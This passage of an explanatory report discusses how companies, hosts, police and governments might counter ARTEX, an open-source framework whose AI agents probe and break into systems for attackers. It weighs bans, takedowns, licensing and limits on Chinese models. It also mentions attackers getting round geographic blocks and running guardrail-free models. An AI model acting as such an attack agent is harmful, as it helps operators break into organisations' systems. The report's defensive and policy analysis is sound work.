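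Companies could make switching harder by telling one another what they find. The NSA, the FBI and CISA recommended this in September to address a separate problem, that Chinese AI companies were copying American models. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies got around geographic blocks by using a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations". The agencies urged American AI companies to watch for unusual accounts and to share intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers. Against ARTEX, the first company in the example could pass on the target's address and the wording of the operator's instructions, and the second could search for both. An unlicensed reseller, though, would have little reason to cooperate.

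When an AI company spots an ARTEX attack, warning the target may help more than banning the attacker. ARTEX's requests contain the operator's goal and the agents' findings, so the company may learn whose supplier portal the agents are testing. A ban might delay the agents only for seconds, but a phone call to the portal's owner could get the portal taken offline. The company would need a way to reach the right person at night, and it would have to read customers' requests closely enough to identify the target, which many customers would dislike.

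Bans can also hit the wrong people. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's service to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October, OpenAI hadn't confirmed what triggered the ban. One disputed case doesn't show how often this happens. But losing an account halfway through a job may stop a tester from finishing it, while a criminal with a pool of stolen keys can carry on.

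### Servers and suspects

Of the 1,465 machines that Censys found with exposed ARTEX consoles, 726 were in the United States, 387 in Hong Kong and 177 in mainland China, according to Kiến Thức. About half were therefore within reach of American courts, and an American hosting company can close a customer's account without a court order. Some of the consoles belong to legitimate researchers, so a host needs evidence of an attack before it closes an account.

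A takedown can work within days, as it did in an older AWS case involving a network of hijacked machines rather than ARTEX. Amazon blocked the control servers' addresses from its own network and automatically contacted the servers' hosting company and domain registrar. The host took the servers offline in less than 48 hours, and the registrar removed the domain name in less than 72.

That was quick for a takedown, but an operator whose attacks each take three hours could complete 16 in a row in 48 hours. The hijacked machines also needed the domain name to find their controller, whereas ARTEX's agents connect to their targets themselves, so the operator can install the software on another rented server and start again.

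Without a backup, though, the operator may lose the shared record of systems and weaknesses. A host that shuts down an ARTEX server should therefore keep a copy of the database for the police. The database may list companies that don't yet know the agents have found a way in.

Some hosts ignore complaints. ELLIO's *sanctioned seized still scanning* describes a Russian hosting network that kept probing other people's systems after sanctions. As activity from its old network fell, a network under another name took over. The old one used about 10,000 addresses at its peak in August 2025, and the new one used more than 400 by November. The pressure may have reduced the scanning but didn't end it. Machines that scan for weaknesses are also easier to replace than a server holding months of an attacker's findings.

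Amazon's warning to AWS customers about the key thefts can have a lasting effect, because a stolen key becomes useless to every attacker who has a copy once its owner replaces it. But Amazon can directly contact only its own customers. Other targets have to come across its published findings and realize the findings apply to them.

The FBI's warning of 13 November summarized 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents, as Cybernews points out. But it brought those reports to organizations that don't follow security companies' blogs, and the FBI asked victims for details that could help investigators connect attacks that seem unrelated.

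In South Korea, police assigned 28 investigators to the bank attacks, according to Realtid, and the financial regulator opened its own inquiry. CrowdStrike had given them a lead from an AI session in which the user asked for a résumé presenting the results of the attacks and supplied personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old man in Guangdong province. The details were contradictory, and CrowdStrike couldn't establish that they belonged to the attacker. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* reports that the man denied involvement and claimed someone had stolen his identity. Logpresso, a Korean security company, found evidence tying him to a Chinese group that sells attacks meant to knock websites offline.

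Korean police can't arrest a suspect in Guangdong, so a prosecution would probably depend on the Chinese authorities. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry was unfamiliar with the case but said that Beijing opposes hacking. Beijing could conceivably cooperate against a thief, but is much less likely to do so against Storm-0940.

### Restricting tools and models

The South Korean case is a good argument for restricting tools like ARTEX. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Reuters that the attacker's skills weren't particularly sophisticated but had proved effective. Without a free, finished framework, the attacker would have needed to build one or find accomplices. The developer could have given the code only to testers with a known employer and a reason to use it. Such a limit has to be set before publication, because nobody can recall 12,000 copies once they have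 been distributed.

Restricting publication would do less to stop a state. PentAGI, HexStrike and Cairn are also open source, and Google's researchers think some attackers may already be building their own frameworks. Salt Typhoon's members could presumably do the same. Restrictions would therefore mainly keep these tools from beginners, which could still spare many small organizations an attack.

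Authorized testers also have good reason to use ARTEX. WorkOS began using it to look for weaknesses in its own internet-facing systems after a researcher's ARTEX agent broke into one of the company's applications. Realtid reports that ARTEX had also won a competition run by the Chinese technology company Baidu in early September, ahead of about 150 teams. If defenders give up ARTEX while attackers keep their copies, only attackers will be able to use it to find weaknesses.

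Licensing is a possible compromise, but licensed tools can still reach attackers. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for professional testers, and attackers have used it for years. A licence would also make testing more expensive. The Dutch agency's GitLab test with ARTEX cost €2, and even a modest annual fee could deter a small company from trying the tool.

Some American officials would rather act against the models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models, which he called dangerous because "they don't have guardrails on them", according to Freedom Bunker. The FBI's findings support the concern about guardrails, at least for the DeepSeek models on attackers' servers. But they don't support his claim that all the attacks come from Chinese models. The FBI found only that Chinese models were the most common, and the extortionist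 Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude.

A US ban on Chinese models could stop American cloud companies from offering them, which would inconvenience operators who rent access there. It wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded or bind resellers in other countries. It could also weaken the tests American companies run on themselves. A company that wants to know whether an agent running on DeepSeek can get into its supplier portal needs to try one. Without an exemption for testers, a ban would prevent the company from doing this, while attackers could still use such agents.
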